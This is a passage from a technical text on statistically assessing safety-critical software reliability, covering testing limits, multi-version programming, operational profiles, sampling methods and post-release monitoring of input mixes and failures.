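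Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could demonstrate the same reliability in 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, and in 16 days for one that receives one input a month. A shutdown system is therefore much easier to assess than a flight controller, which handles ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli thought these times were optimistic, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and checking an answer can take longer than computing it.

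### Extrapolating from repairs

Developers usually test a program, repair it when it fails and test it again. *Reliability growth models* use the lengthening intervals between failures to estimate how reliable the latest version is, without anyone having to test that version from the beginning. They can work well for modest reliability targets. Littlewood and Strigini describe how an analyst can find out when to trust a model by comparing its earlier predictions with the failures that followed.

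Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on six programs whose failure rates researchers had recorded as they removed the bugs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair, 11% after the second and 0.08% after the sixth. On a line fitted to the logarithms of these rates, each repair divides the failure rate by about four. A flight controller with ten inputs a second would need a failure rate of about $3 \times 10^{-15}$ per input, which the program would reach after 23 repairs if the trend continued. But programmers can repair a bug only after it has caused a failure, and the twenty-third bug would cause one failure in about $10^{14}$ inputs, so they would have to wait some 340,000 years for it. For the six programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even though Butler and Finelli assumed that the trend would continue perfectly, far beyond the data.

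The same problem arises outside their model. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later ones are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini report that, in tests of a command-and-control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing and 1,054 seconds after 74,364 seconds. The estimate had grown less than fourfold while testing time had grown nearly twelvefold. In a 1984 study of large IBM systems, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. For safety-critical systems, another concern is that the last repair may have been a bad one, which a model fitted to the earlier trend cannot detect.

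### Several versions of the same program

Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates by combining ordinary components. If three processors vote on each result, the system fails only when at least two are wrong at once. Developers can imitate this by having separate teams write three versions of a program. Suppose each version fails with probability $p = 10^{-6}$ per execution. If the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together with a probability of about $3p^2$, or $3 \times 10^{-12}$. At one execution a second, the system would then fail about once in 100 million hours. Each version's failure rate is high enough to measure by testing, so independence would let developers calculate the system's rate from the test results.

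Butler and Finelli calculated that if the failures aren't independent, the system's probability of failure in an hour could be anything from 0 to about 1%. To find the actual figure, testers would have to measure how often two versions fail together. That rate can't be higher than the system's own failure rate, so measuring it is at least as hard as measuring an ultra-reliable system's failure rate directly. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Developers who took the absence of joint failures as proof of independence would claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

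Experiments with less reliable programs give little reason to assume independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than independent versions would have. One reason is that programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are also harder than others, which can make versions fail together even when the teams have nothing in common. If 1% of inputs are hard, and each version has a 10% chance of failing on each of them but never fails on the rest, then each version fails on one input in 1,000. Two independent versions would fail together on one in a million, but these two fail together on one in 10,000.

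Several versions may still be better than one. Using the Knight and Leveson data, Les Hatton calculated in 1997 that a vote among three versions would fail five to nine times less often than a single version, but developers would need a factor of thousands. Butler and Finelli also saw no prospect that better experiments would settle the matter, because an experiment can disprove a model of joint failures but can't confirm it at rates too low to observe. They concluded that society would have to either relax its requirements to levels that testers can measure or give up checking by experiment whether software meets them, and they found neither option appealing.

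A developer's good record doesn't provide enough assurance either. Littlewood and Strigini treated each use of a development method as a trial that either produces an ultra-reliable system or doesn't. If the method has succeeded ten times out of ten, its chance of succeeding again is 11 in 12 by the formula above. That leaves a 1 in 12 chance of missing the target, which is hard to accept for an airliner. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that someone has confirmed the old ones succeeded.

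### What the numbers assume

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reviewed their argument about twenty years after first submitting it and thought its basic message still held. Some requirements had become stricter. A protection system proposed for a new British reactor was to have a pfd of no more than $10^{-9}$, compared with $10^{-7}$ for the earlier Sizewell B plant. They also explained that they had never set a fixed limit, such as a pfd of $10^{-4}$, beyond which nobody could justify a claim, although people often cited them for one. What testers can show depends on the system and on how much testing they can do.

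Computers had also become much faster and cheaper, which made it practical to simulate very long tests. As the number of tests grows, however, the size of the sample matters less than other doubts, such as whether the test equipment and the oracle are completely trustworthy. Suppose that an assessor gives even odds that a system is unacceptable, and a 1% chance that the oracle is so badly broken that it passes everything. However many tests the system passes, the chance that it is unacceptable never falls below about 1%. Checking the oracle might reduce that chance further.

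An oracle that misses some failures weakens the bound in proportion. If it detects only a random half of them, the 4,603 passes support a pfd bound of 0.002 instead of 0.001. If it can't detect one kind of failure at all, as with the Warsaw specification, the tests give no bound on that kind, however many are run.

The formula also applies only to independent tests. If a suite of 4,603 tests consists of about 460 situations, each repeated ten times with changes that never affect the result, only about 460 tests count, and the 99% bound rises from 0.001 to 0.01. It is easy to overcount tests of a system that runs continuously, because consecutive readings are nearly identical. A controller that takes ten readings a second handles 864,000 in a day, but one calm day does not provide 864,000 independent tests. Littlewood and Wright found independence plausible for reactor shutdowns, because demands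 are far apart in time and the system restarts after each one.

The bound also applies only to the version the testers ran. After even a one-line change, the new version's pfd could in principle be anything up to 1, and the old passes count only if someone can show that the change doesn't affect what those tests demonstrated. If the software changes every week, testers have at most a week to test each version.

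Finally, the tests must follow the operational profile. If one real demand in 200 is of a kind the tests never included, the pfd could be about 0.006 even though the tests gave a bound of 0.001.

### Do software failure rates mean anything?

Some engineers object to the whole approach. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body, Daniels and Tudor argue that statisticians have applied a method suited to hardware to software. Metal corrodes and parts wear out, but a program given the same input in the same state does the same thing every time. The formulas treat running a program as a *Bernoulli process*, a series of independent trials with the same chance of success each time, like tosses of one coin. Daniels and Tudor consider this assumption unwarranted for most software.

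Their clearest example is a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs and fails when the counter wraps round to zero. It works 65,535 times in a row and fails on the next run. By the rule of three, those 65,535 successes would put the pfd below 0.00005. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020. They also object to adding up hours from different machines, because a million copies that each run for an hour provide no evidence that any of them could run for two.

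The usual reply to the point about determinism is that the randomness comes from the inputs. Littlewood explained in 2000 that engineers call software failures "systematic" because the same circumstances always reproduce them, but that nobody knows when those circumstances will next arise. In the toy system, a reading of 328 always causes a failure but arrives by chance. This justifies talking about the probability of failure, but not assuming that the probability stays constant.

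Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, had already set out strict conditions for that assumption. The program must be deterministic and "effectively stateless", meaning nothing left over from one run affects the next. No failure may go undetected, and future inputs must have the same distribution as past ones. A program may use memory during a run, for example to work out how fast a temperature is rising, if it then returns to a known starting state, as many protection systems do. The whole sequence of readings between two resets then counts as one input.

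Ladkin and Littlewood wrote the paper partly because developers were ignoring these conditions. An annex to the international safety standard IEC 61508 lists the failure-free hours needed for each safety level, up to 4.6 billion for the strictest. Assessors told Ladkin of developers who just wanted to "put in the numbers". In one of the paper's scenarios, a client has logged 100 million hours on an operating system, more than the formula requires. But an operating system accumulates state from startup, so each run from startup to shutdown counts as only one trial. The paper also requires future runs to repeat the logged ones exactly, which is stricter than necessary, because the formula only requires both to come from the same distribution. Even that would be very hard to show for a system used in new surroundings.

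Small differences between the old and new use can matter a lot. In some critical software, a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode and stops the normal function. If that combination never occurred in the old use but occasionally occurs in the new one, a long record without failures does not show how reliable the software will be. In another case, developers assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation, but it soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a jammer.

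In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) replied to Daniels and Tudor that none of their examples meets the conditions for a Bernoulli process, so the examples can't show that the model is flawed. Littlewood and Strigini also objected in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, though they welcomed the debate. Years earlier, in the mailing-list discussion *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a co-author of the 2015 paper had denied claiming that all systems necessarily fail in this way.

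Ladkin is right about the theory, as the leap-year program shows. Whether testing finds its fault depends on how the testers choose dates. Four years of continuous operation can miss 29 February, but if a simulator draws the date of each test at random, about one test in 1,461 falls on that day, and 4,603 tests have a 96% chance of including it. Similarly, a tester of the counter who treats each run from switching on to switching off as one test, and draws the run lengths from real use, will find the fault if real runs are often long enough to reach it.

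Daniels and Tudor make the stronger practical argument, since most software keeps state and most operating records were never random samples. They accept that the model may suit a simple interlock without state, and Ladkin and Littlewood agree that a log of failure-free hours usually proves little. The two sides still disagree about whether to keep the method for systems that meet its conditions, and what to rely on for other systems.

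Daniels and Tudor would rely on mathematical proof, which Tudor's company sells tools for, and on the aviation standard DO-178C, which sets no failure rates for software. They report that in the nearly 30 years this standard and its predecessor have been in use, investigators have not attributed the loss of any airliner in passenger service to software that failed to implement its requirements. The record is impressive, but it excludes accidents in which the requirements were wrong, including Warsaw and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Relying on it also means drawing an inference from a long period without failures, which requires assumptions much like those they criticise, such as that new aircraft software resembles the old.

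Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that two opposing camps had used their argument. Some engineers thought that putting numbers on software reliability encouraged self-deception, and wanted stricter development practices instead. Others argued that since nobody could demonstrate $10^{-9}$, regulators were right to certify aircraft software without such a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the two camps disagree about which practices make accidents rarer, which is itself a question about probabilities.

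Leaving the number out can also distort decisions about the rest of a system. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a system that fails if either part C fails or a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C has a failure rate of $10^{-5}$ and the backup $10^{-2}$. Analysts often give the program an absurdly small rate, such as $10^{-31}$, which makes C look like the only part worth improving. If the evidence supports only $10^{-2}$ for the program, the program and its backup fail together at a rate of $10^{-4}$, ten times that of C, so engineers should start with them. An estimate within a factor of ten is accurate enough for this decision.

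Ashmore, who worked at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, also thought that many small embedded programs were now practical to measure. One test rig there ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, with the oracle taking most of the time. At that speed, a 32-core machine could run the 4.6 million tests needed for a pfd of $10^{-6}$ at 99% confidence in under eight minutes. For real-time software, the same formula gives 4.6 million hours of testing, which Ashmore thought stretched plausibility. But if such a program only has to recognise dangerous conditions, and only a few million inputs count as dangerous, testers may be able to try them all.

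## Building an operational profile, and the cost of getting it wrong

A bound on the probability of failure from failure-free tests applies only if the testers drew inputs with the same probabilities as in real use. Somebody therefore has to find out what people will do with the system and how often, usually before anyone has used it.

### From customers to operations

John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described the standard procedure in 1993. The analyst starts with the people who buy the system and works down in five steps to what the program does. The table shows one branch of an invented example, a telephone exchange for hotels and hospitals. Each percentage is a share of the row above it.

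| Step | What the analyst lists | One branch | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Buyers who use the system in similar ways | Hospitals | 40% |
| Users | People who do similar work with it | Switchboard operators | 14% |
| System modes | Conditions that change how people use it | Emergency | 2% |
| Functions | Tasks as the users see them | Calling all doctors on duty | 10% |
| Operations | What the program runs to do the task | Sending the call to pagers | 50% |

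Multiplying the shares gives 0.000056, so 56 uses in a million follow this route. If other groups use the same operation, the analyst adds the products for all routes to it. Functions and operations are separate steps because users can describe their tasks before the program exists, while designers may later split one task into several operations that run different code. The operations can be quite specific. In lecture slides about a call-forwarding service, Musa (1999) gave a probability of 0.18 to a voice call that is answered and whose recipient has no pager.

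Engineers estimate each function's share of use from whatever records exist. Logs of an earlier version show how often people chose each function, and Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, noted that engineers may need to make special studies of existing systems. Without such data, they must ask experts. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for suppliers of the European Space Agency, thought that engineers who know a physical plant can often judge how frequently its control software will perform each function. They were less confident in forecasts for systems that work closely with people, because users take advantage of new functions in ways nobody foresaw. A trial with a prototype can help, but it will understate how much people will use a convenient function if that function is missing or clumsy in the prototype.

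Building an operational profile takes relatively little effort. Strigini and Littlewood report Musa's estimates, which range from a person-week to a person-year. The average for a project with ten developers and 100,000 lines of code over 18 months was about two person-months, or roughly 1% of the developers' time. On one system, 20% of the operations accounted for 90% of use and 20% of the faults caused 95% of the failures, so testing the most-used operations first improved reliability quickly.

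A list of separate probabilities is rarely enough, because inputs depend on each other. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of a program that reads hospital records. If 45% of patients are men and 10% are pregnant, a generator that treats these as independent will make 4.5% of its test patients pregnant men. The profile has to specify how often each combination occurs. If successive inputs are related, as in a spacecraft manoeuvre, it also has to cover whole sequences. Testers often avoid writing down all these probabilities by using a simulator or replaying recorded inputs, which preserve the relationships if the simulator is accurate or the recording is typical. They can check statistically that the generator follows the intended profile, but that check can't show that the profile is right.

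### One program under two profiles

Suppose a program has three operations, A, B and C, which fail with the probabilities in the table. Its users then start using B and C more often, but nobody changes the code.

| Operation | Chance of failure | Share of use before | Adds to pfd | Share of use after | Adds to pfd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90% | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| B | 0.001 | 9% | 0.00009 | 20% | 0.0002 |
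| C | 0.05 | 1% | 0.0005 | 10% | 0.005 |
| Total | | | **0.00059** | | **0.0052** |

The overall pfd rises almost ninefold, and nearly all of the increase comes from C. Moving ten percentage points of use from A to B would add 0.0001 to the pfd, while moving them from A to C would add 0.005. If all three operations had the same failure probability, errors in their shares would not affect the pfd.

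This may partly explain why experiments on profile errors disagree. *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty* (Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo, 2020) describes the earlier results as "quite contradictory". Musa had found that in 99.4% of the configurations he studied, the error in the reliability estimate was less than a fifth of the error in the usage probabilities. Another study found that the error in the estimate grew linearly with the error in the profile. The two findings are compatible. In a weighted sum the error grows linearly, but how steeply depends on how much the operations' failure rates differ, which a tester seldom knows in advance.

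The two profiles could also belong to two customers who use the program at the same time. If each accounts for half of the use, the average pfd is 0.0029, but neither customer's own pfd equals that average. Strigini and Littlewood consider an average profile sensible for predicting total losses across many installations, but useless when a regulator has to license each plant separately.

*Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a large industrial system that engineers tested according to an operational profile. The system's reliability in beta tests still differed from what they expected, which they attributed to differences in the profile.

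### Testing rare operations

To draw a test, a generator picks an operation with the probability given in the profile and then picks input values for that operation. If a suite contains one test of a rare operation on average, random draws will leave that operation out about 37% of the time. *Stratified sampling* prevents this by fixing the number of tests for each operation in advance. In a proportional suite of 1,000 tests, operation A gets 900, B gets 90 and C gets 10.

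Ten tests of C don't provide much information. C fails once in 20 uses, so all ten tests pass 60% of the time, and the whole suite passes 55% of the time. If it passes, the tester would use the rule of three to claim with 95% confidence that the pfd is below 0.003. This is true under the original profile, but after the shift the pfd is 0.0052.

A tester who suspects that C is unreliable can test it more often and correct for this afterwards. If there are $n_i$ tests of operation $i$, of which $f_i$ fail, and the operation's share of use is $P_i$, the estimate is

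$$\widehat{\text{pfd}} = \sum_i P_i \, \frac{f_i}{n_i}$$

Suppose the tester runs 100 tests of A, 400 of B and 500 of C. About 25 tests of C will fail, and they add $0.01 \times 25/500 = 0.0005$ to the estimate, which is the correct amount. Without the correction, the tester would report a pfd of about 0.025, which is more than 40 times too high. The corrected estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.00017. For the proportional suite, the standard deviation is 0.00075, which is larger than the pfd itself.

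*Importance sampling* applies the same correction to individual tests. The tester draws inputs from a distribution $Q'$ instead of the real profile $Q$, and counts each failure on an input $t$ as $Q(t)/Q'(t)$ of a failure. If C makes up 1% of real use but 50% of the tests, each of its failures counts as 0.02. $Q'$ has to include every input that can fail in real use, because weighting cannot recover failures on inputs the tester never draws. Musa and Ackerman describe a cruder version, in which testers leave out repetitive tests that are unlikely to reveal new failures. In their example, engineers expected this to double the failure rate during testing, so they halved the measured rate to predict the rate in use.

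In theory, the estimate varies least when the number of tests for each operation is proportional to $P_i\sqrt{\theta_i(1-\theta_i)}$, where $\theta_i$ is the operation's chance of failure. (Strigini and Littlewood omit the square root, apparently by mistake.) This would give A no tests, B 566 and C 434. But the tester doesn't know the failure probabilities, and if A can fail after all, a suite with no tests of A would miss failures in the operation that accounts for 90% of use. Strigini and Littlewood warn that biased sampling based on a wrong hunch can do more harm than good, and advise that it may be best avoided when the software is expected to pass every test.

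They make an exception for operations whose failure would be especially serious, which can have their own reliability requirement. In the telephone exchange, a suite of 4,603 tests drawn from the profile has only a 23% chance of including the emergency call to the doctors' pagers. If the hospital needs 99% confidence that this call fails less than once in 1,000 times, the testers must run it 4,603 times without a failure.

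### Carrying a bound over to another profile

When the profile changes, the old tests don't become worthless. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out what they still support if none of them failed. Suppose that the suite contained $n_i$ tests of class $i$, whose unknown pfd is $q_i$. The chance that all the tests pass is then about $e^{-\sum n_i q_i}$. Ruling out every combination of values that makes this chance smaller than $\alpha$ leaves those for which

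$$\sum_i n_i q_i \le \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The bound is the largest overall pfd, $\sum p_i q_i$, that this condition allows under the new profile $p$. The condition works like a budget. Each unit of $q_i$ uses up $n_i$ of the budget and adds $p_i$ to the overall pfd, so the worst case spends everything on the class that was tested least in relation to its new share of use:

$$\text{pfd} \le \max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

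If the tests match the profile, all the ratios are equal and the formula gives the rule of three. For the proportional suite above, the worst class after the shift is C, with 10% of use and ten tests. The 95% bound rises from 0.003 to 0.03, which is weak but correct for the new profile. Biased sampling is a poor choice for a suite that is expected to pass, because it also raises the bound. If all the tests in the 100-400-500 suite passed, the worst class under the original profile would be A, and the bound would be 0.027 instead of 0.003.

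A tester can prepare for a shift by adding tests. If 110 more tests of B and 90 more of C all passed, the bound of 0.003 would hold under both profiles. But in this program the extra tests would almost certainly expose the problem, since 100 tests of C would all pass only 0.6% of the time.

Bishop and Povyakalo give a similar example with five classes and 3,000 tests, only six of them in the rarest class. If that class's share of use rises from 0.2% to 10.2%, the 95% bound rises from 0.001 to 0.04. Adding 300 tests of this class in advance would have limited the rise to 0.0022, and adding 300 tests of every class would have prevented it for shifts of up to ten percentage points. They also suggest running at least five tests of every class. With 50 very rare classes, this adds at most 250 tests to the usual 4,600 or so, but it protects the bound only while each class stays below about 0.1%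 of use.

When testers know very little about future use, they can assume only that no class will exceed some maximum share of it. If there are 50 classes and none will account for more than 10% of use, a bound of 0.001 on the probability of failure on demand, at 99% confidence, requires 461 tests of each class. The total is about 23,000 tests, five times as many as with a known profile.

*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) describes an earlier method that uses the program's code instead of classes of input. It assumes that programmers repair every fault as soon as it causes a failure. If a fault causes failures with probability $\lambda$ per test, the chance that it causes no failure in $T$ tests and then causes one on the next is $\lambda(1-\lambda)^T$. This can't exceed about $1/(eT)$, whatever $\lambda$ is, because faults that often cause failures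 tend to be repaired early, and the others seldom cause failures. A program that began with $N$ faults therefore has an expected failure probability of at most $N/(eT)$. With 12 faults and 10,000 tests, this is 0.00044.

To adapt this bound to a new profile, Bishop measures how often each segment of code runs under both profiles and multiplies the bound by the average increase, weighted by segment length. He tried this on two programs with known faults. The first was a reactor shutdown program with 12 faults. If testers used mostly mid-range inputs and real inputs were mostly extreme, its bound would rise 346-fold, because many checks for extreme values had hardly run during testing. If the test inputs were spread evenly over the range, the same real use would raise the bound only 1.2-fold. The second program, from the European Space Agency, had 28 known faults, and its bound rose 3.8-fold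 for a change in one direction and 1.1-fold in the other. In the changes that Bishop plotted for each program, the failure rates calculated from the known faults stayed below the adjusted bounds.

Two programs are not much evidence, and the method relies on an estimate of the number of faults. It also assumes that every line is equally likely to contain a fault and that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its code runs. Bishop recommended using the results to find rarely executed code that needs more tests, but did not think the results could replace testing under a realistic profile.

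Pietrantuono and colleagues try to estimate the failure rate as accurately as possible instead of assuming a worst case. Their Bayesian method treats each class's share of requests and its failure probability as uncertain, and updates them as the system handles real requests. They tested it on five web services that process text. After 500 tests spread evenly over the classes, they changed the profile at random by up to about 30%, sent 2,500 requests, and compared the estimates with the failure rate in another 10,000 requests. The average error fell from 0.0243 after testing to 0.0051 after the 2,500 requests. Part of the improvement probably comes from having six times as much data.

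If the profile keeps changing, old requests can distort the estimate. The method therefore runs several models that use different amounts of history and chooses the one that best predicts recent requests. After a larger change in profile, this reduced the average error from 0.084 to 0.019, although for one service the estimate was still three times the true failure rate. The services were very unreliable by the standards of safety-critical systems, with failure rates of about 3% to 29% across the experiments. A shutdown system that receives ten demands a year would supply data far too slowly, and waiting for it to fail is unacceptable.

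All three methods can miss a change within a class or a segment of code. In the toy shutdown system, testers might treat all readings above 300 as one class. If sudden jumps in temperature replaced gradual rises, that class's share would stay the same and the program would run the same multiplication, so none of the adjustments would raise the bound, even though the pfd could rise from 0.001 to nearly 1.

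### When nobody can predict the use

Many systems have no realistic operational profile. A new product has no usage history, and Strigini and Littlewood note that adding a feature to an old one can change how often people use its existing features. They concede that there is no definitive way to measure a profile's accuracy, and that an error in the profile could in theory make the reliability estimate wrong by any amount.

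How much errors in the profile matter depends on its purpose. Musa found that even a rough profile helps testers improve a program more than conventional testing does. For reliability estimates, errors matter more when the claimed probability of failure on demand (pfd) is lower. If testers have overlooked a kind of input that makes up one demand in 10,000, it can add at most 0.0001 to the pfd. That would barely change a claim of 0.001, but could make a claim of 0.000001 about 100 times too low.

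Realistic testing can therefore still show that a system isn't badly unreliable. Strigini and Littlewood mention the synchronisation fault that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch, which had more than a 1 in 100 chance of causing a failure on a mission. At that rate, 459 realistic tests would have had at least a 99% chance of revealing it. Testers can also try several plausible profiles and report the worst result, and operators can compare the assumed profile with actual use after release.

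These replies work less well against an attacker, who looks for inputs that fail and sends them on purpose. An input that never occurred in a million logged requests can become the most common one the next day. If an attacker could control the temperature reading in the toy system, the program would fail every time. A tester using Bishop and Povyakalo's formula could allow any class to reach 100% of use, which would require 4,603 tests of every class for a pfd of 0.001 at 99% confidence. But this covers only an attacker who can choose the class and not the particular input. *Handbook of Software Reliability and Security Testing* (Daughtrey, Wisniewski and colleagues, 2013) suggests profile-based testing where testers have data or models of how people use the system, and treats security testing as a separate activity driven by new threats and exploits.

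### Operational design domains

The inputs to an obstacle detector on a driverless train are scenes made up of track, weather, signals, vehicles and people, with no fixed list of operations to count. Developers of such systems define an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system has to work, such as certain places, times of day and kinds of traffic. This tells testers which scenes to cover but not how often each will occur. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes adding these probabilities, which would turn the domain into an operational profile.

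Operational profiles are needed because measured accuracy depends on the mix of test inputs. Suppose an image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there should be 90.7%. Both testers could have obtained this figure by weighting their results for cats and dogs by each animal's share in Germany, as in stratified sampling.

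A railway has too many combinations of conditions for anyone to list a probability for each. In Wiesbrock's method, the modeller divides each feature into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind, and estimates how common each class is. The modeller then writes functions for the dependencies between features, such as how temperature varies with the season, and an algorithm calculates the probabilities of the combinations. Testers can use these probabilities to generate test scenes or to reweight tests they have already run, provided that the existing tests include every class that matters.

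Ideally, the modeller keeps dividing classes until the detector is about equally likely to fail on any scene within a class. Wiesbrock admits that this can hardly be done systematically, but reports earlier experiments in which even rough statistical models gave much better results than combinatorial testing. Any feature left out of the model can still hide a change that matters, as the single class of readings above 300 did in the toy system.

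The number of tests also grows because developers of a machine-learning system expect it to fail sometimes and can't require a failure-free run. If the requirement is a failure rate of 0.001 and the true rate is half that, Wiesbrock's formula gives about 31,500 tests to distinguish the two with a 5% risk of error in each direction, compared with 2,995 for a failure-free run.

An average over the whole domain may not be an acceptable target either. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a detector must miss no more than one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion but one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If both groups are equally common, the detector roughly meets the requirement on average, yet it misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Wiesbrock would therefore require testers to demonstrate the target for each group separately, using the model to sample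 realistic scenes within each one. Somebody must first name the relevant groups and conditions, which is laborious for a railway and much harder for a language model that people can ask about anything.

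## Monitoring use to check that the tests still apply

An operational profile is a forecast of how people will use a system. After release, the operator can compare this forecast with actual use to check that the bound that earlier tests placed on the probability of failure on demand (pfd) still applies. Engineers call this online monitoring.

Operators can monitor the mix of inputs, whether the developers' assumptions about the environment still hold, and failures. A problem can show up in any one of these while the other two look normal. If people start using a weak part of the program more often, the mix changes before anything fails. A fault that the testers missed can cause failures even if the mix matches their forecast.

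### Counting the inputs

The operator logs every use, or a random sample of uses, and assigns each one to a class in the test profile. A statistical test then compares the number of uses in each class with the number expected from the profile. If the difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the operator can restrict the system to conditions it was tested in, switch to a simpler backup, or run more tests of the classes that now make up a larger share of use.

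Suppose that a class makes up a share $p_0$ of use in the profile and the operator wants to notice a rise to $p_1$. The number of logged uses needed is about

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

where $z_\alpha$ depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts and $z_\beta$ on how often the test should notice a real rise. For a rise from 1% to 2%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm ($z_\alpha = 1.645$) and an 80% chance of noticing the rise ($z_\beta = 0.842$), this gives 792, or about 800 uses. Among 800 uses, the operator expects 8 of the class if nothing has changed and 16 if its share has doubled. An alarm at 13 or more goes off by mistake about 6% of the time and catches the doubling about 81% of the time.

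In the three-operation program from the previous section, operation C made up 1% of use and failed one time in 20. If C's share rises to 2% and the share of A, which never fails, falls by the same amount, the pfd nearly doubles, from 0.00059 to 0.00109. An operator who counted only failures would need about 18,000 uses to detect this change with the same error rates. Counting inputs by class is more than 20 times faster, provided that C has its own class.

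Larger changes show up sooner. About 30 uses are enough to notice that a class's share has risen from 1% to 10%. But if a class makes up one use in 10,000, noticing that its share has doubled takes about 80,000 uses, or 8,000 years for a shutdown system with ten demands a year.

In practice, monitors run the test repeatedly, so false alarms accumulate. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate produces two or three false alarms a year for each class. With 50 classes, the operator could keep the overall rate near 5% a week by testing each class at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, but detecting the rise from 1% to 2% would then take about 1,800 uses.

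*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes keeping the profile up to date by adding each new use to a running count for its class, but this makes the profile change slowly. If C accounted for 100 of the first 10,000 uses and 16 of the next 800, its share in the running count would rise only from 1% to 1.07%, although its share of the recent uses was 2%. Comparing recent uses separately avoids this delay. The paper also suggests pooling counts from all running copies of a system, which supplies data faster but can hide a change that affects only one customer.

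An operator can also summarise the difference between two mixes in one number. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, use the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the classes' shares. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two mixes give to the same set of classes. Their example has 32 classes of driving conditions, formed from two kinds each of weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed. Because the real mix is known only from limited data, they calculate a range for the distance under different prior assumptions. A wide range suggests that the operator needs more data.

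This distance is a poor guide to small failure probabilities. If the inputs within each class stay the same, the pfd can't change by more than the distance, but a distance of 0.05 would allow the pfd to rise from 0.001 to 0.051. Chance also produces some distance even when the test suite has exactly the right mix. With 32 equally common classes and a log of 800 uses, the average distance would be about 0.08.

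### Checking the assumptions

The claim for the National Research Council committee's protection system assumed at most 10 demands a year. If demands were far more frequent, an operator would need little data to discover it. At a rate of 10 a year, the chance of eight or more demands in the first three months is less than 1 in 200.

The extra demands may also be of a different kind, for example if a faulty control system is causing them. The old tests may then no longer support the claimed pfd.

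Some assumptions can be checked with a single observation. The committee gives the example of a collision-avoidance system that is dependable when two aircraft approach each other at less than the speed of sound. At twice that speed its warnings could come too late, and with a third aircraft nearby, resolving one conflict might create another. A monitor can check both the speed and the number of aircraft. The committee thought that far more failures come from circumstances the specification did not cover than from coding errors, so such checks are worthwhile even for a well-tested program.

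In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose writing the assumptions down as a contract for each machine-learning component that covers things such as sensor quality, weather and response time. When an assumption fails, the component should report that its answer is unknown or degraded. In the design they favour, a monitor switches from a capable but unproven controller to a simpler, verified one when a constraint is violated. The paper is a research agenda and includes no experiment showing how often the switch works.

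A fallback is easier to assess if it does very little. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that a subsystem that only brings a vehicle to a safe stop might not need machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods. They should still test it in the conditions in which it will take over. Those conditions are mostly unusual, so a random sample of ordinary driving would include few of them.

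### Recording the failures

Counting failures during use requires an oracle, a way to judge whether each output was right, that doesn't rely on answers prepared in advance. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain how to build one for a safety monitor that either allows a driverless car's planned movement or intervenes. The operator logs the software version, inputs and driving conditions for each decision, and analysts later judge whether the decision was right.

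When the monitor allows a movement, what happens next usually shows whether that decision was correct. When it intervenes, the car may brake, and a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Analysts then have to simulate what would have happened without the intervention, so the reliability of their conclusion depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

The log also has to distinguish kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad give an invented example of 50,000 decisions in one set of conditions, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor could not tell whether all four were missed dangers or none were. Salako and Muhammad show that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use it conservatively.

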